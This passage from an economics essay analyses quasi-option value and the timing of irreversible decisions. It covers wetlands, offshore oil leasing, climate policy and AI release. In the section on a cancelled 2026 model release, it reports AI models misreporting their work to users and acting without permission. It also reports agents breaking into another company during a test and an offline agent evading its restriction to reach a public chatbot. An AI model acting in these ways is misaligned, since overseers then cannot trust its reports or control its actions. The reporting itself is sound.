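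Such a list also makes the error with N easy to make. If total economic value measures what the wetland is worth when preserved permanently, that value belongs in N. Adding a line for quasi-option value then gives N + QOV, which leaves out the value of being free to build the airport later. If the analyst has instead used a decision tree to calculate L, the extra line counts the value of learning twice.

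*Assessment of regeneration projects in urban areas of environmental interest* (Strazzera, Cherchi and Ferrini, 2010) uses a choice experiment to estimate use and quasi-option values. In a choice experiment, people choose between packages with different features and prices, and researchers infer from the choices what each feature is worth to them. In this one, residents of a Sardinian city chose between plans for improving a nearby coastal wetland. According to the OECD, respondents who knew that there was more to learn about the wetland's scientific and cultural value would pay significantly more for plans that avoided irreversible steps until the information arrived.

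That premium is evidence that people value caution when they expect to learn, but it is probably not L − P, because the respondents compared cautious plans with plans that went ahead. If the plans were otherwise alike, the premium is closer to L − A. It may also partly reflect a dislike of risk, or enjoyment of the features that a cautious plan protects. A planner could use the premium as evidence of what residents want, but adding it to a study that already allows for learning and later choice would risk counting the same advantage twice.

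### Estimates of its size

Fisher and Hanemann thought the correction was substantial in some plausible cases. In one of these, their perennial corn example, the option value was about two fifths of the expected benefit of preservation, although many of the inputs were invented. The OECD manual found only a handful of studies that try to measure option value in real environmental decisions, and warns that its size matters less than whether the prospect of learning changes the choice.

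*Forest conservation in Costa Rica when nonuse benefits are uncertain and rising* (Bulte et al., 2002) examines how much tropical forest to keep rather than convert to farmland. According to the OECD's summary, uncertainty about the forest's value justified keeping more of it than if the value had been known. But this mattered considerably less than the ordinary valuation questions of how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world and how fast its value will rise relative to other goods as forests become scarcer.

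In the Hells Canyon calculation, too, rising demand for an untouched place was enough to reverse the comparison before anyone included an option value. An analyst who adds quasi-option value to a study with poor estimates of the averages may therefore be refining the wrong part of it. However, the OECD says there is too little evidence to tell whether the Costa Rica finding holds elsewhere, and cites one earlier study, from 1996, with a consistent result.

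Corrigan, Kling and Zhao (2008), in *Willingness to pay and the cost of commitment*, reported a much larger effect for Clear Lake in Iowa. They used contingent valuation to estimate how much less people would pay now to improve the lake's water quality if they could instead put off the decision for a year and learn more about what the improvement was worth to them. Zhao and Kling call this reduction a commitment cost. The estimate, from 158 respondents, was more than 75 per cent of average willingness to pay.

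The OECD describes commitment cost as parallel to quasi-option value, but the two can differ in size. Suppose a cleaner lake will turn out to be worth either 100 or 20 to a household, with equal odds, and a tenth of that benefit comes in the first year. If the household must buy the improvement now or never, it should pay up to the expected benefit of 60.

Now suppose the household can also pay the same price next year, after learning what the lake is worth to it. By then the remaining benefit will be 90 or 18. At a price of 30, paying now gives an expected gain of 30. Waiting gives an even chance of gaining 60, so the expected gain is also 30. At any price between 30 and 60, waiting is better, so the most the household should pay now is 30. The commitment cost is 60 − 30 = 30.

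Quasi-option value is much smaller than the commitment cost. At a price of 30, waiting without news is worth 54 − 30 = 24, and the news adds only 6. At a price of 60, it adds 15. The commitment cost is larger because a household that pays now gains the whole of any price cut, while one that waits gains half of it on average, since it has an even chance of buying. The price therefore has to fall by 30 to close a gap of 15 between waiting and paying now. So the 75 per cent figure does not mean that quasi-option value was three quarters of the value of cleaning up the lake.

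In this case, the prospect of learning more is also a reason to delay improving the environment. The household's irreversible act is paying for the clean-up, so the option value comes from keeping its money for another year. An analyst who always counts quasi-option value as a benefit of the greener alternative would get the sign wrong.

If the survey's wording tells people they can decide next year, their answers already have the commitment cost subtracted, and a further deduction for learning would count it twice. Their answers could also be too low for a decision that can't be delayed. Suppose the clean-up costs 40 per household and can only be done now. The expected benefit of 60 justifies it, but an analyst who used the 30 from a survey that allowed for delay would reject it.

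The Clear Lake estimate is based on the stated intentions of a small sample, for one lake and a delay of one year, so it can't settle how large quasi-option value usually is. But the study gives some reason to think that people already consider the chance to learn when they answer such questions, so it is risky to add or subtract another figure for learning afterwards.

### Offshore oil leases

US law requires the Department of the Interior to publish a schedule of oil and gas lease sales every five years. The schedule covers the outer continental shelf, which runs from a few miles to about 200 miles off the coast. The department has to weigh the oil and gas it expects companies to find against damage to the environment and the coast, and it uses cost-benefit analysis to do so. Once it sells a lease, it largely gives up control over when drilling starts. It may cancel a lease only in unusual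 circumstances, and has to pay compensation.

Livermore argued that the department's method made leasing look better than it was. For each area, the analysts took the market value of the expected oil and gas, subtracted the costs of production and environmental damage, and added the gain to consumers from lower prices. They compared the result with a scenario in which the area stayed closed. One programme used a constant oil price of $46 a barrel. A later draft used three prices, but only to show how the result would change with the price. It did not account for the department's ability to choose again after learning the price, an omission Fisher and Hanemann had warned about.

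Waiting could bring new information, because oil prices move a great deal, new technology may make extraction cheaper, and researchers may learn more about how likely and how harmful spills are. Livermore wanted the department to count the lost option value as a cost of opening an area and to raise the minimum bid it would accept for a lease.

The size of the cost depends on which study the analyst is correcting. In 2010, the department paid for a study of slower leasing. The study found that slower leasing would raise revenue from bids, but that delays in royalties and rents would cancel most of the gain. It assumed that technology would improve but ignored uncertainty about how fast. It therefore came close to comparing A with P, and the right correction would be quasi-option value alone. The department usually compared leasing an area with keeping it closed, which is closer to N, so that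 comparison needs simple option value as well.

Livermore's rule is that drilling today is justified only if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs plus the option value lost by drilling. This works if "option value" means the value of the whole right to act later, which is one of his definitions. But he also describes real option value as the value of the information gained by waiting. With that meaning, the rule leaves out simple option value and can wrongly justify drilling.

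Both definitions give 3.75 dollars for his lemonade stand because simple option value is zero there. If the friends waited until Saturday but learned nothing about Sunday's weather, they would expect to take in 40 dollars on Sunday after spending 45, so they wouldn't open. An oil tract that is profitable on average today will often still be profitable on average in five years, in which case the definitions give different figures.

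A lease sale transfers part of the option to the buyer. The company can usually wait several years before drilling, and will pay more for the lease because of this. Livermore accepts that, for private costs and benefits, the company's option is worth nearly as much as the government's over the relevant periods. Counting the whole value of waiting for better oil prices as lost in the sale would therefore overstate the cost of leasing. His case is stronger for spills and other damage for which the company won't bear the full cost. News about these could change what the public would want, but a bidder has little reason to pay for the chance to respond to it.

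Livermore roughly estimated what was at stake. Hahn and Passell had estimated in 2010 that, with oil at 50 dollars a barrel, drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge and in offshore areas then closed to it would bring benefits of 578 billion dollars and cost 255 billion. Dixit and Pindyck had found that, under plausible assumptions, the price of oil should be about twice the cost per barrel before it is worth drilling at once. Livermore therefore doubled the cost to 510 billion, which cut the net benefit from 323 billion to 68 billion.

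Doubling the cost is a useful test of whether to drill now or wait. On these figures drilling now passes, but it would fail if costs were about 13 per cent higher. If the estimates are right, the net benefit of drilling now is still 323 billion, and the 68 billion is only the margin by which it passes the test. Subtracting another 255 billion in a report on the project's benefits would count a cost that nobody pays.

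Davis and Schantz made a second calculation that included only uncertainty about prices. They assumed that oil in a developed field is worth a third of its market price per barrel and that getting the field to that stage costs $7.32 a barrel. The project then breaks even at a price of about $22, but they found that it was better to wait until the price reached roughly $37. Livermore notes that their model, in which prices don't tend to return to an average, gives higher option values than one in which they do. He expected option value to change the decision mainly for tracts that were barely profitable or that carried a risk of very large damage, and to make little difference for the most profitable tracts.

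He also thought the department was open to a legal challenge. Courts are reluctant to choose between technical methods, but he argued that they can easily see when an entire class of benefits is missing. He cited a 2007 ruling against a fuel-economy analysis that had put no money value on reducing carbon emissions. In 2014 he argued the point himself for the Center for Sustainable Economy, an Oregon non-profit that was challenging the 2012–2017 leasing programme.

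The Center lost its case in the D.C. Circuit, *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015). The judges accepted that delaying an irreversible decision can bring a real economic benefit, which economists can sometimes measure, but held that the law did not yet require the department to quantify it. The Center had not offered an established method for offshore leasing, and it conceded that the oil industry had no settled practice of calculating the value of environmental information. The department would have had to predict progress in drilling, transport, oceanography and alternative energy, and then estimate benefits and harms that nobody yet knew about. The judges quoted Livermore's own article to show how much data this would take.

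The department had also considered the value of waiting. It had looked at delaying sales until it knew more about drilling safety and spill response, and it had scheduled sales in the Chukchi and Beaufort Seas late in the programme so that it could gather more information. The Center did not dispute this. It objected only that the department had not quantified the value, so the Center's case was weaker than it would have been if the department had left the value out completely.

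The D.C. Circuit called its holding narrow. An agency may not replace a well-established quantitative method with a description merely for convenience, and the judges suggested that the answer might be different once quantitative methods for option value were in common use. The ruling therefore does not give agencies general permission to ignore option value, nor does it decide which formula they should use. One judge dissented, but only because he thought the Center had not shown it was entitled to sue.

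The opinion treats "informational value" and "option value" as the same thing, and it lists benefits of waiting that go beyond information, including cheaper and safer drilling, better tankers and less need for fossil fuels. If the department expects these improvements, they belong in its average estimates of the costs and benefits of leasing later, and so in P. Only the chance to respond when progress turns out better or worse than expected belongs in quasi-option value. If the department lowered its estimate of future spill damage because it expected safer equipment, then added an informational value that included the same equipment, it would count the improvement twice.

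Congress has since settled part of the timing question with a July 2025 law that requires at least 30 lease sales across the Gulf of Mexico by 2040, in addition to those already in the 2024–2029 programme. In August 2025, the D.C. Circuit described this requirement in *Healthy Gulf v. DOI* and upheld the 2024–2029 programme. The department can't postpone the required sales beyond the dates Congress set, so an estimate of the value of waiting longer could inform an argument for changing the law, but not the department's decision about those sales.

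## When waiting teaches nothing or closes other options

Postponing an oil lease may bring news about prices or spills, but it will rarely reveal how much oil lies under the seabed, because finding that out requires drilling. The quasi-option values calculated so far all assume independent learning, in which information arrives while the land or the technology stays untouched. Under dependent learning, the decision-maker may learn nothing by waiting, and L is then no higher than P. In the running example, both would be 50, quasi-option value would be zero, and releasing the technology at once, worth 70, would be better than waiting.

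Freeman made this point in the second part of his 1984 article. J. R. Miller and F. Lad made it independently the same year, in *Flexibility, Learning, and Irreversibility in Environmental Decisions*. Fisher and Hanemann disputed the first part of Freeman's article but accepted this point, writing that the case for some development is stronger if only development can supply the information. They doubted that this happens often, and they thought the practical result depended on how much development it takes to learn.

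### Oil wells and wild plants

Fisher and Hanemann's example of dependent learning is oil off the California coast. Nobody knows whether the offshore structures hold oil in commercial quantities, and exploratory wells are the likely way to find out. The uncertainty here is about the benefits of development, whereas in most earlier applications of quasi-option value it was mainly about environmental damage or the benefits of preservation. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants, for example, without anyone clearing the land. A plan to clear it may draw attention to the plants and prompt the research, but the knowledge still comes from the research.

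Research takes money and planning, so the information doesn't arrive by itself. Fisher and Hanemann still count learning from research as independent learning, because the decision to do research is separate from the decision to develop.

One project can involve both dependent and independent learning. A company may have to drill to find out how much oil a field holds, but a survey ship can find out what lives on the seabed above it without drilling. The same experience can also be dependent learning for one decision-maker and independent learning for another. The builders of the first dam on a river system learn how it affects fish after it is too late to change their minds, but anyone considering a second dam can use that information before deciding.

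### A trial release

Suppose the developer in the running example can release the technology to a fraction $f$ of its eventual users in the first period, and that only a release can reveal the truth. Suppose also that benefits and harm are proportional to the number of users. The trial then brings 20$f$ at once. If the news is good, the developer releases the technology to everyone and gains 100. If it is bad, the developer goes no further and loses 400$f$ through the users who already have it. The trial is worth

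$$20f + 0.9\times 100 - 0.1\times 400f = 90 - 20f.$$

A trial with 1 per cent of users is worth 89.8. Full release is worth 70, and no release is worth 50 because it teaches nothing. The best choice is the smallest trial that still gives the answer. This result depends on Freeman's assumption that any development at all yields the information, so the first user provides as much information as all the others together.

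The trial is the cautious choice here, since a developer who could not run one would release the technology to everyone. It is the bolder choice when the bad outcome has a probability of 0.3, because full release is then worth −30 and a developer who could not run a trial would not release the technology at all. A trial is worth 70 − 100$f$, which is positive for any $f$ below 0.7. Quasi-option value is zero in this case because waiting teaches nothing, so an analyst who calculated only that would miss the value of the information, which is almost 70 if a very small trial can provide it.

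All of this requires the harm to grow with the size of the release. An organism that breeds in the wild, or a program that copies itself, might do the whole damage however few copies the developer releases. The value of a trial is then

$$20f + 0.9\times 100 - 0.1\times 400 = 50 + 20f.$$

The trial still reveals the truth, but too late to avoid the loss of 400. The developer does best to release the technology to everyone, for a value of 70. If the probability of the bad outcome is 0.3, the value is −50 + 20$f$, which is negative for every $f$, so the developer should release nothing. A small trial is not the best choice in either case.

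Fisher and Hanemann use the term "information production function" for the relation between the amount of development and the information it yields. Let $q$ be the probability that a trial of size $f$ reveals the truth, and return to harm that grows with the number of users and a bad outcome with a probability of 0.1. If the trial reveals nothing, the developer releases the rest in the second period anyway, because the expected gain is positive. The value is

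$$50 + 20f + 40q(1-f).$$

The last term is the expected loss avoided by acting on the news, and it shrinks as the trial grows because fewer users are left to protect. The best trial size depends on how $q$ rises with $f$.

| What a release reveals | Best first release | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Any release reveals the truth | as small as possible | just under 90 |
| The probability rises steadily and reaches 1 at a tenth of users | 10% | 88 |
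| Nothing below half of users, the truth from there on | 50% | 80 |
| The probability equals the share of users | 75% | 72.5 |

In the last row, the developer releases the technology to three quarters of users and gains only 2.5 over full release. A trial is worth much more when the first few users reveal most of the information. Fisher and Hanemann likewise concluded that the policy implications depend on how quickly the returns to further development diminish, and that an intermediate amount of development may be best.

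A good trial also reduces the amount worth spending on other research. If a tenth of users is enough for a trial to reveal the truth, a laboratory study that revealed it without any release would raise the developer's expected value only from 88 to 90, so the study would be worth at most 2. If any release causes all the damage, a trial can't replace the study, which is then worth 20.

### What a delay can close off

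Delay costs least when an asset left alone keeps its value. Costello and Kolstad argue that this is often true of minerals. Under Harold Hotelling's 1931 rule, the profit from a unit of an exhaustible resource rises at the discount rate, so the owner of a marginal mine is indifferent between digging now and later.

They illustrate the consequence with a fable about a kingdom where a gold mine would yield a profit of 50 billion but has a 1 per cent chance of also doing 51 billion of environmental damage. Mining at once has an expected value of 49.49 billion. If the king could first learn whether the damage would occur, and the delay cost nothing, he would mine in 99 cases out of 100, for an expected 49.5 billion. Waiting would then be better, but only by 0.01 billion. If the delay cost even a tenth of a per cent of the profit, the king should mine at once. Delaying a dam by a year does have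 a cost, because its benefits come a year later and are no larger.

Some opportunities don't last. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the market for the technology will disappear while the developer in the running example waits for news. Waiting is then worth 0.75 × 90 = 67.5, which is less than the 70 from releasing now. Quasi-option value falls only from 40 to 30, so it is still positive. Releasing now is the better choice once the chance of losing the market exceeds about 22 per cent.

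In climate policy, both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects. A country that closes a coal plant and builds a replacement can't recover the money if warming turns out to be mild. If it waits, the carbon dioxide it emits in the meantime stays in the atmosphere for centuries. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000), Robert Pindyck described the sunk costs of a policy, which favour waiting, and the "sunk benefits" of the damage it avoids, which favour acting early.

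Suppose warming is equally likely to be severe or mild. Cutting emissions costs 100. If society never cuts them, severe warming does damage of 300 and mild warming does none. The irreversible act is now the spending on emission cuts. If cutting at once prevents all the damage, then A = −100 and N = −150.

If society waits to learn how severe the warming is, it spends the 100 only in the severe case, but the emissions in the meantime do some damage that nobody can undo. If that damage is 40, then

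L = −0.5 × (100 + 40) = −70,

P = −100 − 0.5 × 40 = −120.

Waiting for the news is the best choice, and quasi-option value is 50. If the damage during the delay is 140 instead, L falls to −120 and cutting emissions now is better, even though quasi-option value is still positive at 30.

Recoverable spending also favours early action. With the smaller damage of 40, suppose society could get back 80 of the 100 after learning that warming was mild. Cutting emissions now would then cost 60 on average, which is less than the 70 from waiting. The decision therefore depends on how much acting early or waiting would cost if it turned out to be a mistake, not just on whether the climate damage or the spending is irreversible.

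Charles Kolstad's *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996) found that a pollutant's persistence gives a reason for extra caution today only if, after bad news, society would want to remove the pollutant faster than it decays. If society could respond well enough by emitting less from then on, nobody would regret that past emissions can't be taken back. Alistair Ulph and David Ulph, in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997), found that the results for irreversible development of land do not generally carry over to global warming, where the prospect of learning can justify either higher or lower emissions now.

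In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2002), Pindyck also explained why uncertainty may delay a policy even when both its cost and the environmental damage are irreversible. Adopting a policy commits society to its cost and to a whole path of lower emissions, whereas a short delay adds only the emissions of that period. This reasoning is convincing for damage that builds up gradually, but much weaker if a short delay could push the climate past a point of no return, as the example with damage of 140 suggests.

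### When two developers can release

A single planner who waits for news can be sure that the technology stays unused in the meantime, but a developer with competitors can't. In *Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry and Dixit-Pindyck option values under strategic interactions*, Fujii and Ishikawa (2011) extended the two-period model to two risk-neutral players who each care only about their own payoff. Their 2013 journal article reaches the same conclusions.

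In their model, players who develop at the same time share the payoffs equally. If one develops early and the other follows, the leader takes the whole immediate benefit and a share $k$ of later payoffs. When the truth becomes known before the second period, the follower develops only after good news, so the leader bears the whole loss if the news is bad.

Their formulas give these expected payoffs to one of two developers in the running example. The immediate benefit stays at 20 in the first row and rises to 60 in the other two.

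| Case | Both wait | Wait while the other leads | Lead while the other waits | Both release now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's share 0.8, news coming | 45 | 18 | 52 | 35 |
| Leader's share 0.1, no news | 25 | 45 | 65 | 55 |
| Leader's share 0.1, news coming | 45 | 81 | 29 | 55 |

When the leader takes 80 per cent of the later gain, each developer does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. Each ends up with 35, although each would have 45 if both waited. A planner in charge of both would wait for the news and gain 20 in total, but the competing developers gain nothing from it because both release before it arrives.

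When the follower takes 90 per cent, the prospect of news leaves both developers worse off. Without it, both release the technology and get 55 each, which is also what a planner would choose. With news on the way, each prefers to let the other take the risk of going first, so both wait and get 45 each. The expected value of information is −20 for the two together, whereas for a single decision-maker it can't be negative.

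The Dixit–Pindyck value is also −20 here. If each developer had to release now or never, both would release and they would have 110 together. The freedom to delay leaves them with only 90. Fujii and Ishikawa assume that early development always brings a positive immediate benefit. They find that the expected value of information and the Dixit–Pindyck value are then equal for a planner but can differ when players compete.

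Quasi-option value needs a new definition in this setting because the two developers would never both wait without news, so P no longer describes anything they would do. Fujii and Ishikawa instead calculate how much more it would take to make a developer go first. In the middle row, a developer gains 40 by leading. In the bottom row, a developer would need an extra 16 to lead while the other waits. Fujii and Ishikawa's quasi-option value is the change from a gain of 40 to a shortfall of 16, which is 56. Their measure equals the planner's 40 only when the leader and the follower share the later payoffs equally.

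So the quasi-option value can be 56 even when the news leaves both developers worse off. It is no longer a conditional value of information, and a regulator who read it as one would publish news that would be better withheld. Fujii and Ishikawa suggest matching the measure to the regulator's powers. A regulator who can only choose whether to pass information on needs the expected value of information. The Dixit–Pindyck value is relevant to a regulator who can make the players commit now, for example by issuing free development rights that lapse unless used at once.

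Costello and Kolstad examine an industry in which every mine owner would like to wait for better information, but their combined delay would affect the market. In equilibrium, mineral prices rise more slowly than under Hotelling's rule, which restores some of the cost of delay that the rule removes for a single small mine.

### Two models of AI adoption

Economists disagree about how fast society should adopt artificial intelligence partly because they assume different kinds of learning. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), model an economy with many sectors that can switch to a new technology. The technology raises productivity growth, but people may misuse it, and society learns about that danger over time. Some sectors may be unable to give it up once they depend on it. In their model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually,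 typically slowly at first and faster later.

One of their seemingly paradoxical results is that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. A small change to the running example produces a similar effect. With an immediate benefit of 45, releasing at once is worth 95 and waiting for the news is worth 90. If the later gain and the later loss both double, releasing at once is worth 145 and waiting is worth 180. The technology is more valuable on average, but the developer should now wait, because more depends on the second-period decision and the immediate benefit has not changed.

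The decisive assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same rate however widely people use the technology. In the running example's terms, the news arrives even while the technology is unused, so waiting forgoes some early benefit but no information.

Joshua Gans changed this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, regulators learn which harms matter by watching people use AI, so slower adoption means slower learning. He finds that this generally favours faster adoption, because harms come to light sooner and regulators can respond. The case for faster adoption is even stronger if society can reverse it. In the running example, likewise, full release is worth 110 when a recall can prevent the harm, and there is then no reason to begin with a small trial.

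If the developer can't recall a product, learning that depends on use supports some early use but not necessarily rapid adoption by everyone. When a few users reveal most of what there is to learn and the harm grows with the number of users, the best first release is small. Learning from use strongly favours wide adoption only when many users are needed to reveal the harm, or when a recall would prevent most of it.

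Neither model measures how people actually learn about AI, which probably differs from one harm to another. A company can test whether an AI model follows instructions before selling it. Learning in a laboratory how ten years of use will affect schools or the job market would be much harder. A single rule for the pace of adoption would treat these harms alike. Acemoglu and Lensman reach a related conclusion about sectors. In their model, regulating every sector the same way helps but generally doesn't achieve the best outcome.

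### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after testing it, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model was better than the company's earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two respects. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

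Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed the decision in a statement quoted in AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for reporting its work to users. She added that OpenAI wants its development inside the company to be safe too, but sets "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users.

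If release is the irreversible act, this is a case of independent learning. OpenAI trained the model, tested it and got bad news while it could still hold the model back, which is the situation L describes. Releasing a model that runs on the company's own servers is only partly irreversible, because the company can withdraw it later. But the company can't undo everything the model has already done for its users, such as sending a message or breaking into a system.

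Customers had to wait nearly two months for a newer version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its new frontier model for the hardest projects. The delay did not remove every problem of the kind that had stopped GPT-6.1. The new model's system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

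The case looks different if the dangerous act is training a model or running it inside the company. OpenAI could hardly have found these faults without first training GPT-6.1 Astra, so learning about them was dependent. Some harm can also occur before any release, and cancelling a launch does not prevent it. Earlier in the summer, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. As Mint notes, many of the publicly known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release.

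Another incident occurred on 20 September, during training of a different model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that an agent that was supposed to be offline got round the restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had further safeguards.

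That pause postponed the risky act, but it also kept OpenAI from learning what only training and testing could show. The company could still investigate past incidents and improve its monitoring without another training run. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access. This resembles a smaller trial release, because the company still learns from training while exposing less of the outside world to a mistake. But this protection works only if the restriction holds, and the agent in September had got past one.

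## Arguments for caution about AI that misuse option value

OpenAI could test GPT-6.1 Astra before deciding whether to release it. Many arguments for slowing AI down concern more powerful systems that nobody has built yet, so the benefit of waiting depends on what people would learn or prepare in the meantime. An advocate of delay can easily count this benefit twice, in an argument with four steps:

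1. Releasing an advanced AI system now risks a catastrophe.
2. Delay avoids the expected cost of that catastrophe.
3. Delay also keeps a choice open, and this has an option value.
4. The avoided cost and the option value both count in favour of delay, so an analyst should add them.

Each of the first three steps can be true. In the running example, releasing the technology now carries a one-in-ten chance of losing 400, an expected loss of 40. A developer who waits for the news avoids that loss but forgoes the early benefit of 20. The quasi-option value is the same 40, not an additional benefit. Without the news, the developer would release the technology one period later at the same odds, so waiting avoids the loss only because of the news.

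| Effect of delay | Correct sum | Faulty sum |
|---|---|---|
| Early benefit forgone | −20 | −20 |
| Expected catastrophe avoided | +40 | +40 |
| Quasi-option value | already counted | +40 |
| Balance | +20 | +60 |

Waiting is better by both calculations here. But if the early benefit is 45, the correct balance is −5 and the faulty one is +35, so a developer using the faulty one waits when it would be better to release.

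The second step is also too strong when the news is unreliable. Suppose a test catches a share $s$ of dangerous systems and never raises a false alarm. Delay avoids an expected loss of 40$s$, and the correct balance is 40$s$ − 20, so the test is worth waiting for only if it catches at least half of the dangerous systems. An analyst who counts the whole 40 as avoided catastrophe and then adds a quasi-option value of 40$s$ gets 20 + 40$s$, which is positive even for a test that catches nothing.

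When the danger is greater, the benefit of releasing the technology later can be counted twice instead. If the bad outcome has a probability of 0.3, delay forgoes 20 and avoids an expected loss of 120, a net benefit of 100. Quasi-option value is now 70, the expected gain from releasing the technology after good news. The net benefit of 100 already depends on the developer collecting this gain, so adding 70 to it counts the gain twice.

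But with the same odds, an analyst could start from the value of giving up the technology for good. Giving it up avoids the 120 but forgoes the early 20 and the later 70, which leaves 30. It is then correct to add a quasi-option value of 70, for a total of 100, because a developer who expected no news would never release the technology. So a writer who mentions both an avoided catastrophe and an option value may not have made a mistake, depending on whether the first figure is for delaying the technology or abandoning it.

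The four-step argument is a reconstruction. None of the published texts discussed below double counts outright, and few contain a sum where double counting could occur. They are more prone to three other faults: concluding that waiting is best because quasi-option value is positive, mislabelling risk aversion as option value, and assuming that delay will bring information.

### Survival as an option

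Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, have used option value to argue for preventing human extinction. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes the argument. Someone unsure whether humanity's future will be good or bad might still want to prevent extinction, because people could learn more and decide later. Extinction is irreversible, but if humanity survives, "we can always shut everything down later."

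The irreversible act here is extinction, and the alternative is to wait, learn and then choose. Suppose a good future is worth 100, a bad one −150 and extinction 0, and that both futures are equally likely. If people would recognize a bad future and end it, survival is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. Quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck value are also both 50. The calculation involves no double counting, and waiting follows from these assumptions.

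The critic objects to the assumption that people will be able to choose. In the worst futures, the inhabitants are unlikely to have the ability or the motivation to reflect on their situation and change it. If they would end a bad future only one time in ten, survival is worth 50 − 0.9 × 75 = −17.5 on the same figures. The argument works only if they would end it at least one time in three. These figures are arbitrary. Someone who expects the future to be good on average doesn't need option value to favour survival.

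A passage quoted in the same post applies the objection to futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions about settling space than we would because they would want different things. The post also quotes Lukas Gloor's reply to people who thought that even a small credence in the value of creating good futures made preventing extinction a top priority, because survivors could decide later. Gloor thought this argument gave "by far too much weight" to option value.

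The objection matches a warning from research on business strategy. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a real-options model of how firms adopt AI, cites Adner and Levinthal for the point that not every series of decisions is a real option. The holder needs "a credible right, bounded downside, and a meaningful future exercise decision." People trapped in a bad future would have no such decision to make. Likewise, delaying the release of an AI system preserves a choice only if somebody will later be able to hold the system back.

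### The option to buy time

In July 2026, about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short public statement. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, and the signatories said the world lacked the tools to slow the whole field deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

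This use of "option" is close to the Dixit–Pindyck sense, since the signatories want a right to delay without an obligation to use it. In the running example, if competition would otherwise force an immediate release, the ability to delay is worth the Dixit–Pindyck value of 20, but it is worth nothing if the early benefit is 45.

If these cases are equally likely and nobody can yet tell which will arise, the ability to delay is worth 10 on average. Developing it is worthwhile at any cost below 10, even though there is a 50% chance that nobody will use it.

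The signatories therefore don't make the mistake of inferring "wait" from the existence of an option. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* likewise describes them as asking for the ability to brake if necessary. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, people could sign even if they thought the evidence did not yet justify slowing down.

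The purposes listed in the statement are partly about preparation rather than information. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar case on a podcast, saying the field might have to slow down to leave "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels" (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Hardening could include repairing software before an AI system can attack it, which would be useful even if nobody learned anything new about the system.

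Preparation raises P, the value of waiting without news, and can reduce the value of the news. In the table, releasing now is always worth 70.

| During the delay | P | L | QOV | Gain from waiting for news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 50 | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| Preparation halves the possible loss, to 200 | 70 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Research halves the chance of the bad outcome, to 0.05 | 75 | 95 | 20 | 25 |

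If society hardens itself enough to halve the possible loss, waiting without news is worth 20 more. But the gain from waiting for reliable news is still 20, because a developer who knows the truth avoids the loss whatever its size. Hardening and learning are partly substitutes here. An advocate who added 20 for hardening to the original 40 for learning, then subtracted the forgone benefit of 20, would get 40, twice the correct gain. This double count is harder to notice than the one in the four-step argument because hardening and learning are different activities.

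### Amodei and the use of extra time

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, signed the statement and then argued for slowing down now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the question about any delay was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks there was no good answer in 2023, when some people first proposed a pause. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like doing psychology with "experiments on bacteria."

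He thinks current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He also thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

This is an argument about quasi-option value, although Amodei doesn't use the term. In the running example, it amounts to saying that $s$ was close to zero in 2023 and is much higher now. He gives a reason why delay would be informative now, rather than assuming that it always is. Assessing that reason means checking whether faults found in today's models are a reliable guide to faults in stronger ones.

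Part of the benefit he expects isn't information, however. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he wants more time for: "operational excellence," alignment, testing, and interpretability (research into what happens inside AI models). Testing and interpretability can reveal that a system is dangerous, which raises L. Better alignment can make a dangerous system less likely, which raises P as well. An estimate of the benefit would have to include both effects in one calculation, as in the last row of the table.

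Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, insists on this second kind of benefit. He argues that the choices of developers and governments change the risk, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. The running example is too simple for his argument because its probability stays at 0.1 whatever the developer does.

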